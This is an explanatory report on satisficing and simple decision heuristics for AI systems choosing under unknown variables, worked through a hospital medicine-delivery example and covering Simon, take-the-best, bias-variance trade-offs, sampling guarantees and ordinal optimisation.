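# Can an AI system reliably choose a good enough response when important variables are unknown?

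## What it means to choose a good enough response

Satisficing means searching through the options until one meets a set standard and then choosing it, whereas optimising means finding the best option. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficing in his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* as a procedure for people and organisations that lack the knowledge and computing power to compare every option. An AI system faces the same difficulty when it must give one answer but has more candidates than it can examine and lacks some of the facts that determine whether the answer will work.

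Suppose a hospital's supplier of refrigerated medicines fails overnight, and an AI system must choose one replacement delivery plan. A plan consists of a supplier, a carrier, a route, a departure time, a vehicle and a way of splitting the order. With ten possibilities for each, there are a million plans. These make up the *option space*, the set of all responses the system could choose. One plan in twenty, or 50,000 in total, would be good enough. The system ranks plans by a *proxy score*, its own measure of a response's quality, which may differ from the true quality. Here the score combines price, distance and the carrier's record of punctuality, but omits whether cold storage works along the route. If the refrigeration at a depot is out, the medicine will be unusable even if it arrives on time. The condition of the cold storage is therefore an *unknown variable*, a fact that affects how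 well a response turns out and that the system does not know, whether or not its model includes it.

### Why the system cannot check everything

A computer can apply a formula to a million plans in seconds, but collecting the facts that go into the formula takes longer. Suppose the system needs two seconds per plan to query the carrier's bookings and the depot's loading slots. Checking a million plans then takes about 23 days. If a hospital needs an answer within the hour, the system can check only 1,800 plans, of which about 90 would be good enough if it draws them at random. Adding one more choice with ten options turns a million plans into ten million.

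In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) call a decision problem intractable when it has so many options or possible states that neither a person nor a computer can identify the best option. Their examples include chess, which has roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, and many scheduling and itinerary problems.

With enough time to score all million plans, a system would know which one scores highest on price, distance and punctuality, but not whether it is among the 50,000 that are good enough. A plan might even score well because its depots are cheap, and they might be cheap because they have no backup generators.

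### Simon's answer: search, aspiration level, stopping rule

The theories of rational choice that Simon wanted to replace offered two main rules for choosing when the outcome is uncertain. Under the expected-value rule, the chooser multiplies the pay-off of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the option with the highest total. Under the max-min rule, the chooser takes the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Simon objected that both rules require the chooser to attach a pay-off to every outcome and rank all the pay-offs consistently, and that the expected-value rule requires probabilities as well. He added that the scheme has no room for "unanticipated consequences", and he saw no evidence that people carry out such computations in choices of any complexity.

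His own procedure starts by cutting the pay-offs down to two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the *aspiration level*, the standard an option must meet to count as good enough. The chooser then works as follows:

1. Mark out a set of outcomes that are all satisfactory. Call it S′.
2. Search for an option *a* whose possible outcomes, S<sub>a</sub>, all lie inside S′.
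3. Where options come up one at a time, stop at the first that passes, and take it.

The last step is the stopping rule. Simon illustrated it with a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. One objection is that the rule counts $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, though any sensible seller prefers $25,000. One of Simon's replies was that the seller may have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, so he never gets to choose between the two. Another was that classing every outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory can be a fair approximation when extra gains matter less and less. That reply suits the hospital rather well, because if the ward needs the medicine by noon, a delivery at six is hardly better than one at seven.

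Searching for a good enough option can take far less work than searching for the best one. In rough trials on two chess positions, Simon estimated that looking eight moves ahead for each player would involve about 10<sup>24</sup> lines of play. He examined fewer than 100 lines by searching for a clearly won position instead of the best move.

He also allowed for several aspiration levels, one for each thing the chooser cares about. The hospital could set separate levels for price, arrival time and temperature, and a plan would have to meet all of them. A low price couldn't make up for medicine that arrived too warm, as it could if everything were combined into a single score. This helps only if someone has set a level for temperature.

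In an appendix, Simon worked out the house seller's ideal aspiration level. On any day, it is the price he could expect to get by holding out and choosing well on later days, and he should accept an offer that beats it. Statisticians and economists later developed this idea into formal stopping rules. But the calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the offers still to come. In Simon's account, a seller without that knowledge starts with a high level and adjusts it as offers come in. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Alternatively, the chooser keeps the level the same and widens the search.

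For a hospital, lowering the standard for a plan is very different from widening the search for one. Medicine spoils at the same temperature however long the search has lasted, so a system that lowers its standard after an hour of failure only changes what it counts as satisfactory. Widening the search takes more time but keeps the standard that patients need.

A more important gap for this report is that S<sub>a</sub> may leave out outcomes that could really follow. Simon pointed out that if the search finds an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, a satisfactory outcome is certain. This is true only if S<sub>a</sub> is complete. In the hospital's model, no plan has "arrives warm" among its outcomes, so a plan can pass the test in step 2 and ruin the delivery.

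Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a 1956 article in *Psychological Review*, as Artinger and colleagues recount. He showed how an organism with very limited mental abilities could survive by using a satisficing strategy well suited to its environment. That fit is essential to the strategy's success. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, which simulates a loose version of the organism, shows how much vision and direct movement matter when resources are rare. In the hospital example, an hour of random search through 1,800 plans is ample if one plan in twenty is good enough. If only one in a hundred thousand were, the same search would most likely find nothing.

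Athenarium's online essay *Rationality, search, and satisfaction* quotes Simon's 1978 remark that a decision-maker can satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one, and that neither approach is better in general. In the hospital example, ranking all million plans by the proxy score is the first approach, and examining a few hundred plans and telephoning the depots is the second.

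### Four meanings of "good enough"

People use "good enough" for at least four different standards, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the system has given each of five plans a score out of 100 and, for now, that the scores are right. The cost column puts money, staff time and stock borrowed from other wards on the same scale.

| Plan | Score | Cost | At least 70 | Within 5 points of the best | In the top two of five | Worth more than it costs |
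|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 95 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| B | 82 | 60 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | 74 | 80 | yes | no | no | no |
| D | 66 | 40 | no | no | no | yes |
| E | 50 | 55 | no | no | no | no |

No plan passes on all four meanings, and no two meanings pick out the same plans.

In the original account of satisficing, the standard is a fixed threshold, here 70. This is convenient because the system can test each plan on its own and accept one that passes, whether or not a better one exists.

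A system can establish that a plan is within a margin of the best only if it knows how good the best plan is, or at least an upper limit on it, and that is hard to find out when most of the options are unexamined. In the literature that Artinger and colleagues review, the closest concept to this meaning of "good enough" is the semi-order, a ranking in which the chooser treats options as equal when they differ too little to tell apart. With a margin of five points, a plan scoring 90 counts as equal to one scoring 86, and the plan scoring 86 counts as equal to one scoring 82, yet the plan scoring 90 beats the one scoring 82. A system that keeps swapping one plan for another that counts as equal can therefore end up with a much worse plan than it started with.

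Whether an option falls in the top share depends only on its rank. The system can therefore use this standard when the order of its scores is probably right, even if their size is probably unreliable.

The fourth meaning comes from Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, who wanted a rule fit for designing machines as well as for describing people. They give every option two separate values. Accuracy, written μ<sub>A</sub>, measures how far the option achieves the goal, and liability, written μ<sub>L</sub>, measures what it costs or exposes the chooser to. An option *u* is good enough in a given state of the world θ when

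μ<sub>A</sub>(u, θ) ≥ b · μ<sub>L</sub>(u, θ)

where *b* sets how heavily the cost counts. Goodrich and colleagues interpret the cost of an option as the pay-off from rejecting it. If that pay-off is the same for every option, the right-hand side becomes a constant and the rule turns back into a fixed threshold. Their example is a driver who stays behind a slow car on an almost empty road. Overtaking would be better, but following still does more good than harm, so nothing obliges the driver to change. The table takes *b* as 1. With *b* at 0.9, all five plans pass, even plan E. Somebody has to choose *b*, just as somebody has to choose 70, and the result can hang on a small difference.

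These meanings also give different results when every option is bad. If every score in the table were 40 points lower, no plan would reach 70 and none would be worth its cost, so the hospital would have no acceptable plan by either of those standards. Yet plan A would still be within five points of the best, and A and B would still be the top two. A standard that only compares options with one another will always accept at least one. Goodrich and colleagues raise the same objection to optimising, because the best available option is sometimes unacceptable.

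The discussion so far has assumed that the scores are correct. If they aren't, the plans that score best can be confused with the plans that would work. One plan in twenty would work, so that group and the top twentieth by score each contain 50,000 plans. But they need not be the same plans, and if cheap depots tend to have poor refrigeration, the two groups may overlap very little. The hospital needs a plan that meets a threshold on true quality, which here means that the medicine arrives cold and on time. A threshold on the proxy score helps the hospital only to the extent that the score tracks true quality.

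### Three kinds of not knowing

How well a rule can handle the cold-storage problem depends on what information the system lacks. In this example, plan A relies on a refrigerated depot, so it is worth 90 if the depot works and 0 if it fails. Plan D uses insulated boxes instead and is worth 66 either way. These values ignore costs.

If the system has records of how often the depot fails, the probabilities are known. If the depot fails on 30 per cent of days, plan A has an expected value of 0.7 × 90 = 63, and plan D is better. If it fails on 10 per cent of days, plan A has an expected value of 81 and is better than plan D. Artinger and colleagues use the term "risk" for situations where the probabilities are known.

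A system's model may instead include refrigeration but not how often it fails. Artinger and colleagues call this ambiguity, where a known variable has unknown probabilities. The expected-value rule can't be used without those probabilities. The max-min rule still works, and it selects plan D because the worst case for plan A is 0. Goodrich and colleagues observe that using the max-min rule amounts to assuming the least favourable probabilities.

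Finally, the model may leave out refrigeration entirely. Plan A then appears to be worth 90 and plan D 66, so both rules choose plan A. The max-min rule doesn't help here, because it protects only against the bad outcomes on the list. Artinger and colleagues reserve the word uncertainty for such cases, where nobody can list all the possible states and consequences in advance. They cite the statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected-utility theory, who held that his theory should not be applied to planning a picnic, his example of such a case. Philosophers use the term *unawareness* for the condition of a decision-maker whose model omits some relevant possibilities.

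The terminology can mislead, because Goodrich and colleagues follow an older convention and use "uncertainty" for cases where a variable is known but its probabilities are not. The underlying distinction still matters. Artinger and colleagues conclude that under risk, satisficing is typically inferior to optimising, but that it can do better than complex methods when the model is incomplete or the problem is intractable. Much of the case for simple rules depends on this claim.

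A problem can also move from one kind to another. The hospital example is missing a variable, refrigeration, which the pharmacist can add only after thinking of it. Adding a refrigeration column, even one filled with question marks, gives the system a known variable without probabilities, which is enough for a max-min rule to prefer the insulated boxes. A year of depot records would supply the probabilities.

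### One response, and two kinds of reliability

The system in the example must name a plan because it follows a *single-response policy*, under which it always commits to one response and never offers alternatives, abstains or asks for help. Satisficing does not require such a policy. Simon acknowledged that his procedure does not guarantee that a satisfactory option exists, and a system that finds none could message the pharmacist. People seem to resist such forced choices. When Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute, they were extremely reluctant to stay within the options he allowed. They tried to invent new ones that depended less on the uncertain event.

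Whether such a policy is reliable depends on whether "reliable" means reliable on average or in the worst case. Average reliability is the share of decisions that turn out acceptable across all the situations the system meets. Worst-case reliability is the share that turn out acceptable in the least favourable of those situations. Suppose one rule is to always send medicine through refrigerated depots, which succeeds on 99 per cent of ordinary days but only 20 per cent of days with a regional power cut. Another is to always use insulated boxes, which succeeds on 94 per cent of days, with or without a power cut. If power cuts happen on one day in a hundred, the depot rule is more reliable on average, because it succeeds about 98 per cent of the time overall. The insulated-box rule is more reliable in the worst case, because it still succeeds on 94 per cent of days with a power cut.

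A hospital could reasonably care about the average result, which the expected-value rule uses, or the worst case, which the max-min rule uses. The original satisficing procedure is stricter than it looks, since it accepts an option only if every outcome on its list is satisfactory. The system may not have the correct frequencies needed to calculate an average or the complete list of cases needed to identify the worst one.

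There are four views on what a system should do when important variables are unknown. One is that simple rules work well because so much is unknown. Another is that a system can guarantee an acceptable response with a stated probability by sampling candidates and stopping according to a fixed rule. Supporters of limited optimisation argue that aiming for a good enough score is safer than aiming for the highest one. Critics of always giving a single response argue that the system should sometimes offer several plans, ask a question or decline to answer. The disagreement is about which unknown variables a rule can allow for, whether the system can recognise a good enough response, and whether it can be reliable over a long series of decisions if it is reliable in a single one.

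## The case that simple rules work because much is unknown

A *heuristic* is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information or examines only some of the options. In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his coauthor Henry Brighton argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information, even when getting and processing the extra information takes no time or effort. This goes further than the usual defense of heuristics, which is that they give up some accuracy to save effort and reach an answer sooner. Gigerenzer and Brighton call this a less-is-more effect, meaning that more information improves predictions only up to a point, after which it makes them worse.

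The claim does not cover decisions under risk, where all the probabilities are known and, as Artinger and colleagues accept, optimisation remains the standard. But a hospital rarely knows all the probabilities. It may have records of a few hundred past deliveries, and the system must use them to estimate how much a carrier's punctuality or a route's length matters. Those estimates can be badly wrong, so a rule that needs fewer of them has fewer sources of error.

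### Three rules applied to two delivery plans

Suppose the search has left two plans, F and G, and the system must judge which is more likely to deliver usable medicine. It has four *cues*, facts that help predict the result. Each plan has a score out of ten on each cue, and higher is better.

| Cue | Validity | Plan F | Plan G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual carrier | 0.80 | 9 | 4 |
| Short route | 0.70 | 5 | 6 |
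| Few handovers | 0.65 | 6 | 7 |
| New vehicle | 0.55 | 7 | 8 |

A cue's validity is the share of past comparisons in which it pointed to the better option, counting only those where the two options differed on the cue. If the plan with the more punctual carrier turned out better in 80 of 100 such comparisons, the validity of punctuality is 0.80.

*Take-the-best* uses one cue per decision:

1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
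2. Stop at the first cue on which the options differ.
3. Choose the option that this cue favours.

Here the carriers differ in punctuality, so the rule chooses plan F without using any other cue. It would also choose F if the scores were 5 and 4 instead of 9 and 4. In the original version, each cue had only two values, such as whether a city had a major-league football team, so ties were common and the rule often needed a second or third cue.

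*Tallying* counts the cues in favour of each option. Three cues favour plan G and one favours plan F, so the rule chooses G. The system needs to know that a short route is better than a long one, but not how much better.

*Equal weighting* adds up the scores. Plan F gets 27 and plan G gets 25, so the rule chooses F. If F's carrier had scored 5 for punctuality, F's total would have been 23 and G would have won. Gigerenzer and Brighton treat equal weighting and tallying as the same rule, which is correct when every cue has two values. With finer scores, the two can give different answers, because one large difference can outweigh several small ones in a sum but not in a count. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) makes this distinction in its definitions of the rules.

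The standard alternative is multiple regression, which uses past deliveries to estimate a separate weight for each cue and allows for overlap between cues. For example, long routes tend to involve more handovers, so a regression estimates the two weights together to avoid counting the same drawback twice. All three simple rules ignore that overlap.

### Why ignoring information can reduce error

Suppose the system has to predict how many minutes late a carrier will be, and the true average on this route is 10. The system learns from a sample of past trips, and a different sample would have led to a different prediction. Averaged over all the samples it might have had, the squared error of its prediction has three parts:

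total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely predictions from different samples scatter around their average. Noise is the variation in lateness that remains even when the prediction equals the true average, such as a delay caused by an accident.

The formula takes only a few lines to derive. Write the actual lateness as f + ε, where f is the true average and ε is the noise, and let p be the prediction from one sample and m the average prediction over all samples. The error is then

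(f + ε) − p = ε + (f − m) + (m − p)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and some cross-products. The cross-products average out to zero, because ε averages zero and doesn't depend on the sample, while p averages m. That leaves the noise, the squared bias and the variance.

Suppose there are only two possible samples, both equally likely, and the true value is 10 minutes. A simple rule predicts 10 minutes from one sample and 12 from the other. Its average prediction is 11, so its bias is 1, and each prediction is 1 away from that average, so its variance is 1. Its squared errors are 0 and 4, which average 2. A flexible model predicts 8 minutes from one sample and 12 from the other. Its average prediction is correct, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 4 and its squared error is 4 every time. Before noise, which adds the same amount to both, the simple rule's average squared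 error is half the flexible model's.

The simple rule has the lower error only while data are scarce. If variance is inversely proportional to the amount of data, as it is for a simple average, the two methods have equal error with three times as much data. With four times as much, the flexible model has an error of 1 and the simple rule has an error of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, because more data reduces its variance but not its bias.

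A simpler curve can also predict temperatures better than a more complex one. In *Fast and frugal forecasting*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009) fitted curves of increasing complexity to New York's daily temperatures for 2004 and used them to predict 2005. A very wiggly curve, a polynomial of degree 25, had an average error of 4.3°F for 2004, compared with 5.1°F for a smoother curve of degree 4, but the smoother curve predicted 2005 best. The simplest curves did worse than the degree-4 curve in both years, so a curve can be too simple.

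Gigerenzer and Brighton also tested whether take-the-best succeeds because of its low variance. Practically any flexible model can reproduce take-the-best's choices, so the heuristic cannot owe its success to lower bias. They changed one step of the heuristic so that it ranked each cue by its validity given the cues already checked. The modified rule accounts for overlap between cues and fits past data better, but it predicted no better than the complex models, so ignoring the overlap seems to have helped the original heuristic.

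### Contests between simple and complex methods

In the 1970s the psychologist Robin Dawes and others found that equal weights predicted almost as well as weights estimated by regression, and sometimes better. Their comparison was slightly uneven because they tested only the regression on fresh data. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein corrected this in 1999 with 20 datasets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Every task was to say which of two things scored higher on a measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate.

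Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report that regression fitted the training data better than the simple rules did. On new data, take-the-best beat regression, tallying and a version of itself that checks cues in random order, each by at least two percentage points. Take-the-best looked up an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression and tallying.

A two-point lead is small, and the rankings don't show how often even the winner was wrong. Collins, in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings*, a review on his blog, gives the school drop-out figures from the original chapter. Regression fell from 72 per cent correct on the training half to 54 per cent on the test half, while take-the-best fell from 65 to 60. Since guessing by coin toss would get 50 per cent, take-the-best's lead over its rivals would do little to reassure a hospital that needs an acceptable plan.

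Later studies compared simple rules with stronger methods. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that Nick Chater and colleagues (2003) tested take-the-best against a neural network, two methods that judge new cases by their similarity to stored ones, and a program that builds decision trees. Each method had to judge which of two cities was larger. Take-the-best matched or beat the others when the methods were trained on up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they were trained on more. However, the test included the training cities, which favours models that memorise. When Brighton retested the methods only on cities they had not seen, take-the-best outperformed the others at every sample size.

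Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe a 1979 study in which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested 22 forecasting models on 111 business and economic series and found that a very simple model relying mainly on the latest observations predicted better than more complex ones. Further forecasting competitions up to 2000 confirmed that complex methods don't always forecast better. But in the fifth competition, held in 2020 on tens of thousands of series of Walmart sales, the leading entries used machine learning. Variance is much less of a handicap for complex methods when they have so many related series to learn from.

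The best-known contest of this kind concerns investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of risk and return, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this equal split, known as 1/N, with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. Every month, each model used the previous ten years of data to choose a portfolio for the following month. No model was consistently better than 1/N on return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio), on the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio, or on the amount of trading. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, among the 15 methods, 1/N ranked first on guaranteed return, second on trading and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

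The number of estimates each method needs helps explain the result. For 25 assets, Markowitz's method needs 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances, a total of 350 estimates from 120 months of data, while the equal split needs none. DeMiguel and colleagues conclude that the losses from estimation errors outweigh the gains from optimal diversification. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison and still found the equal split hard to beat. *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* proposes ways to beat it, and notes that the success of earlier remedies for estimation error depends on the sample size.

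There appears to be no direct comparison of take-the-best or tallying with the machine-learning systems of 2025 or 2026. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (2026) argues that simple heuristics can still have lower overall error than modern AI methods because their variance is so much lower, but it supports this with theory and older results instead of a new test. *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) trained four machine-learning models on 300 simulated choice sets and tested them on 1,500 others. Which model learned best depended on the rule that had generated the choices, but the comparison did not include a simple rule. The old results may not carry over, because a model that has already learned from a huge number of other problems may bring useful assumptions to the hospital's small set of records, and so may avoid the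 high variance of a regression fitted to those records alone.

### Heuristics as extreme assumptions

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) accept that simple rules sometimes outperform methods that use more information, but deny that this is because ignoring information is an advantage in itself. Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, an assumption about which answers are likely, and revises it as data come in. The stronger the prior, the less the data can change it.

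Their starting point is ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

where X contains the cues for past comparisons and y contains the results. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past, and the second penalises large weights. With θ at zero this is ordinary regression. Raising θ corresponds to a stronger prior belief that the weights are close to zero.

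Parpart and colleagues also assume that the system has the correct direction for every cue, so no weight can have the wrong sign. As the prior grows stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and the ratios between them approach one. Only the ratios matter when comparing two options, so weights of 0.01 and 0.01 lead to the same choice as weights of 1 and 1. At the limit, the system is tallying. A second model, in which the prior suppresses only the information about overlap between cues, becomes take-the-best at its limit.

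This puts regression at one end of a scale and the heuristic at the other, with many models in between. When Parpart and colleagues tested these models on the same 20 datasets that Czerlinski and colleagues used, an intermediate model did best on every dataset at every sample size. They conclude that a system should give uncertain information less weight instead of ignoring it. On one dataset of house prices, take-the-best beat ordinary regression with 20 training cases but lost to it with 100.

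They also found that the regression end of the scale beat tallying when all the models were given the direction of each cue in advance. Tallying had therefore done well earlier partly because the regressions had estimated the wrong direction for some cues. If the pharmacist can tell the system that fewer handovers are better, the case for tallying is much weaker.

Defenders of heuristics can reply that they already accept part of this argument, since Gigerenzer and Brighton cite ridge regression as a method that predicts better by accepting some bias. They can add that someone has to choose the strength of the prior. The simulations tried a range of strengths and recorded how each performed on test cases. This shows that a better model exists, but not that a system would have picked it beforehand. A system can find a good strength by trial if it has plenty of records, but if it has very few,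 its choice of strength is another estimate that may be wrong.

A preprint, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), argues that when the reliability of the cues is uncertain, the optimal procedure is to consult them in order of validity and stop early. This procedure makes the same choices as take-the-best under certain conditions, and the same choices as tallying when the cues are equally valid. It made the same choice as take-the-best in all 26,696 simulated comparisons that met the conditions for take-the-best. This confirms that the mathematics is consistent, but it doesn't show that real problems meet the conditions.

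The argument of Parpart and colleagues is more persuasive for an AI system. They allow that intermediate models might be too demanding for a brain, but a computer can fit a ridge regression to a few hundred deliveries almost instantly. Heuristics remain attractive for the first few dozen deliveries, or when nobody has recorded how past plans turned out.

### No rule wins on every problem

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to undermine any general claim that simple rules work. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that all search methods that never try the same option twice perform equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem of a given size. Suppose, for example, that the system can try three plans, each of which either works or fails, so there are eight possible patterns of success and failure. The first plan it tries works in four of them. It finds its first success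 on the second try in two patterns and on the third try in one, and in the last pattern no plan works. These counts are the same for every order of search, even one that depends on earlier results. Wolpert had already proved a similar result for how well learning methods predict cases outside their training data.

It follows that a rule isn't good just because it is simple. Regression and neural networks aren't inherently good either, and Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves say that no single strategy is always best. They argue that a rule succeeds when it suits its environment, which they call ecological rationality.

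The theorems also depend on giving every possible problem equal weight. In most of those problems, past outcomes don't help predict future ones, so a carrier that has been on time for ten years is no more likely than any other to be on time tomorrow. Real deliveries are more regular, and any rule that exploits the regularity can do better than average. The theorems do imply that a win on 20 datasets isn't evidence about every kind of problem. The win is evidence about a hospital's medicine deliveries only if those deliveries resemble the datasets in the ways that affect how well the rule performs.

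### Sensible rules that make odd choices

Another objection is that even a well-chosen rule can lead to choices that look irrational. In *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Thorstad (2022) imagines a traveller looking for a hotel that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and serves breakfast. If she follows Simon's satisficing procedure, she takes the first hotel that meets all four criteria. She may turn down an excellent hotel at $100 with a generous rewards programme because it is six miles away, and book a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. On reflection, she would probably wish she had chosen differently.

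Thorstad traces this to three features of satisficing. It treats a room at $149 and a room at $1 as equally affordable. It doesn't let a strength in one respect make up for a weakness in another, though a hospital sometimes wants that restriction. It also ignores anything outside the list of standards, so the traveller misses out on a rewards programme, but the hospital could fail to ask about refrigeration.

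Simon replied by judging the procedure instead of the choice. He wrote that behaviour is procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, if satisficing was a reasonable way to look for a hotel, booking the hotel it led to was reasonable too. Thorstad objects that this requires the same verdict on the deliberation and the resulting action. He argues for judging the two separately, so that a person can deliberate sensibly and still make a bad choice.

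Keeping them separate makes sense for the hospital. The pharmacist may have been right to install a simple rule even if it sent the medicine through a depot with no working refrigerator. Simon's standard can help decide whether to blame the people who chose the rule, but it does not make the delivery acceptable. A rule's reliability depends on how often its choices are acceptable.

### What the system must know to pick the right rule

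If no rule suits every environment, the system needs to know something about its own. Goldstein and Gigerenzer list the conditions that favour each rule. Take-the-best does well when some cues are much more valid than others, the cues overlap and information is scarce. Tallying does well when the cues are about equally valid and overlap little. An equal split does well when outcomes are hard to predict, records are short and the resources must be divided among many options.

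These conditions are not entirely settled. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite earlier work in which tallying did well against regression when the cues were correlated, so the two lists conflict on whether correlated cues favor tallying.

The choice between plans F and G can depend on how much the cues overlap. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a test for when take-the-best is optimal, provided that the cues are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed. The test converts each validity v into odds, v/(1 − v), and checks whether each cue's odds exceed the product of the odds of all the cues ranked below it. (They state it with logarithms, which is equivalent.) Punctuality has odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The other three cues have odds of about 2.33, 1.86 and 1.22, and their product is about 5.3. Punctuality fails the test, so if the cues are independent, the system should choose plan G, as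 tallying does. But if the number of handovers adds no information beyond the length of the route, that cue drops out, the product falls to about 2.9, and plan F becomes the better choice. The system therefore can't decide between the two rules without knowing how much the cues overlap, which both rules let it avoid estimating.

Passing the test would not show that take-the-best is the better rule either. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial environments in which take-the-best had no bias and compared it with the version that allows for overlap. Take-the-best was more accurate in one and less accurate in the other, almost entirely because of differences in variance.

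Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a rule for systems that cannot rank their cues. The system stops as soon as two cues favour the same option, and chooses that option. This works well when cues are easy to look up and little is known about their validity. Going down the table, the system finds one cue that favours F and then two that favour G, so it chooses G.

Choosing among rules also needs a method, and choosing that method needs another. Thorstad discusses this regress as a second paradox of bounded rationality. In practice, a system can end the regress by testing each rule on past cases it has set aside and keeping the one that does best. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) takes another approach, training models on decision problems written by language models. The trained models adopted the heuristics people use in each type of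 problem, but the study measured how closely the models matched human choices, not how often those choices were correct.

Testing rules on past cases can account for some variables that the system doesn't represent. Suppose the shortest routes go through depots with poor refrigeration, and the hospital has recorded every spoiled delivery. Short routes will then have low validity as a cue in the records, so take-the-best will move that cue down its list or reverse it. The system will make better choices without representing refrigeration.

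That works only if the hidden variable has affected the recorded results and keeps behaving as it did. If the hospital recorded arrival times but not temperatures, the short routes will look excellent under every rule, including the intermediate models of Parpart and colleagues. If a depot's cooling fails for the first time tonight, the records contain no warning of it. We can learn little about such new failures from most of the 20-dataset contest, because the researchers split each dataset into training and test halves, so whatever the cues left out probably affected both halves in much the same way.

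The forecasting and portfolio contests are harder tests, because the methods had to predict later months from earlier ones and conditions could change in between. The equal split performed well there, partly because it doesn't use past data, which could be misleading, and partly because it never puts all the money in one asset. A hospital could spread its risk in the same way by dividing the medicine between two vehicles, but this would not protect against a problem at a depot where both are loaded.

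## The case that sampling and a stopping rule can guarantee an acceptable response

The simple rules above choose between plans the system has already found, but the system will never examine most of the million plans. Supporters of random sampling argue that this hardly matters. If a sizable share of the plans would work, a small number of random draws will almost certainly include one, and the system can stop when it finds a plan that works.

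### Why the number of options hardly matters

Suppose one plan in twenty is acceptable and the draws are independent, so each has a 5 per cent chance of being acceptable whatever came before. One draw fails with probability 0.95, and N draws all fail with probability 0.95<sup>N</sup>. The chance of at least one acceptable plan is therefore

1 − 0.95<sup>N</sup>

This comes to about 95 per cent with 59 draws and 99 per cent with 90. At two seconds per plan, 59 draws take about two minutes.

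The formula does not include the total number of plans, so 59 draws are enough for a million plans or a trillion if one in twenty is acceptable. If there are only 100 plans, five of them acceptable, and the system never draws the same one twice, 45 draws are enough.

To use this result, the system needs an *acceptance test*, a check that decides whether a candidate is good enough. Without one, it can't identify the about three acceptable plans among the 59. With a correct test, it can check each plan as it is drawn and stop at the first that passes. With a limit of 59 draws, it makes about 19 on average. In the 5 per cent of cases where no plan passes, a system with a single-response policy has to return one that failed.

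The share of acceptable plans matters a great deal:

| Acceptable share | Draws for a 95% chance | Time at two seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 minutes |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 7 days |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 190 years |

When acceptable plans are rare, the number of draws needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one is roughly three divided by their share of all plans. The hospital can make 1,800 draws in its hour, which is enough only if at least one plan in about 600 is acceptable.

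The guarantee depends on the share of plans that are acceptable tonight, not the average share over many nights. Suppose one plan in ten works on half of all nights, and none works on the other half because the carriers are on strike. The average share is one in twenty, but 59 draws will find an acceptable plan on only about half of the nights. Still, 59 failures in a row would suggest that tonight's share is below one in twenty, because such a run would be unlikely otherwise.

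The guarantee depends on the share of acceptable plans among the system's draws, which can differ from the share among all plans. The system draws from a *base distribution*, the probability distribution of candidates before any selection. A system that favours carriers with good records might raise a tiny share to one in twenty, while one that keeps proposing the same cheap depots might lower it to zero. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If 59 draws amount to only ten different plans with minor variations, the chance of finding an acceptable one is closer to 40 per cent.

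### Ordinal optimisation: good enough with high probability

In the 1990s Yu-Chi Ho, an engineer at Harvard, and his colleagues built a theory of search on this kind of calculation. They studied systems such as factories and communication networks, where judging one design can take many long simulations because the results are noisy. Their method, *ordinal optimisation*, looks for a design in the top few per cent instead of the best one. Ho, Zhao and Jia (2007) summarise it in *Ordinal Optimization Fundamentals*: "Instead of the best for sure, we seek the good enough with high probability."

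The method compares designs without measuring each one precisely. A person holding two boxes can usually tell which is heavier, but not by how much. Similarly, when a system averages repeated noisy measurements, the chance of putting two designs in the wrong order falls exponentially with the number of measurements. The error in each estimated value shrinks much more slowly, since halving it takes four times as many measurements.

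Lau and Ho (1997), in *Universal Alignment Probabilities and Subset Selection for Ordinal Optimization*, define a good enough design as one in the top n per cent. By the formula above, the chance that 1,000 uniform random draws include no design from the top 5 per cent is about 5 in 10<sup>23</sup>. The remaining problem is to choose a shortlist from the 1,000 when their scores are unreliable.

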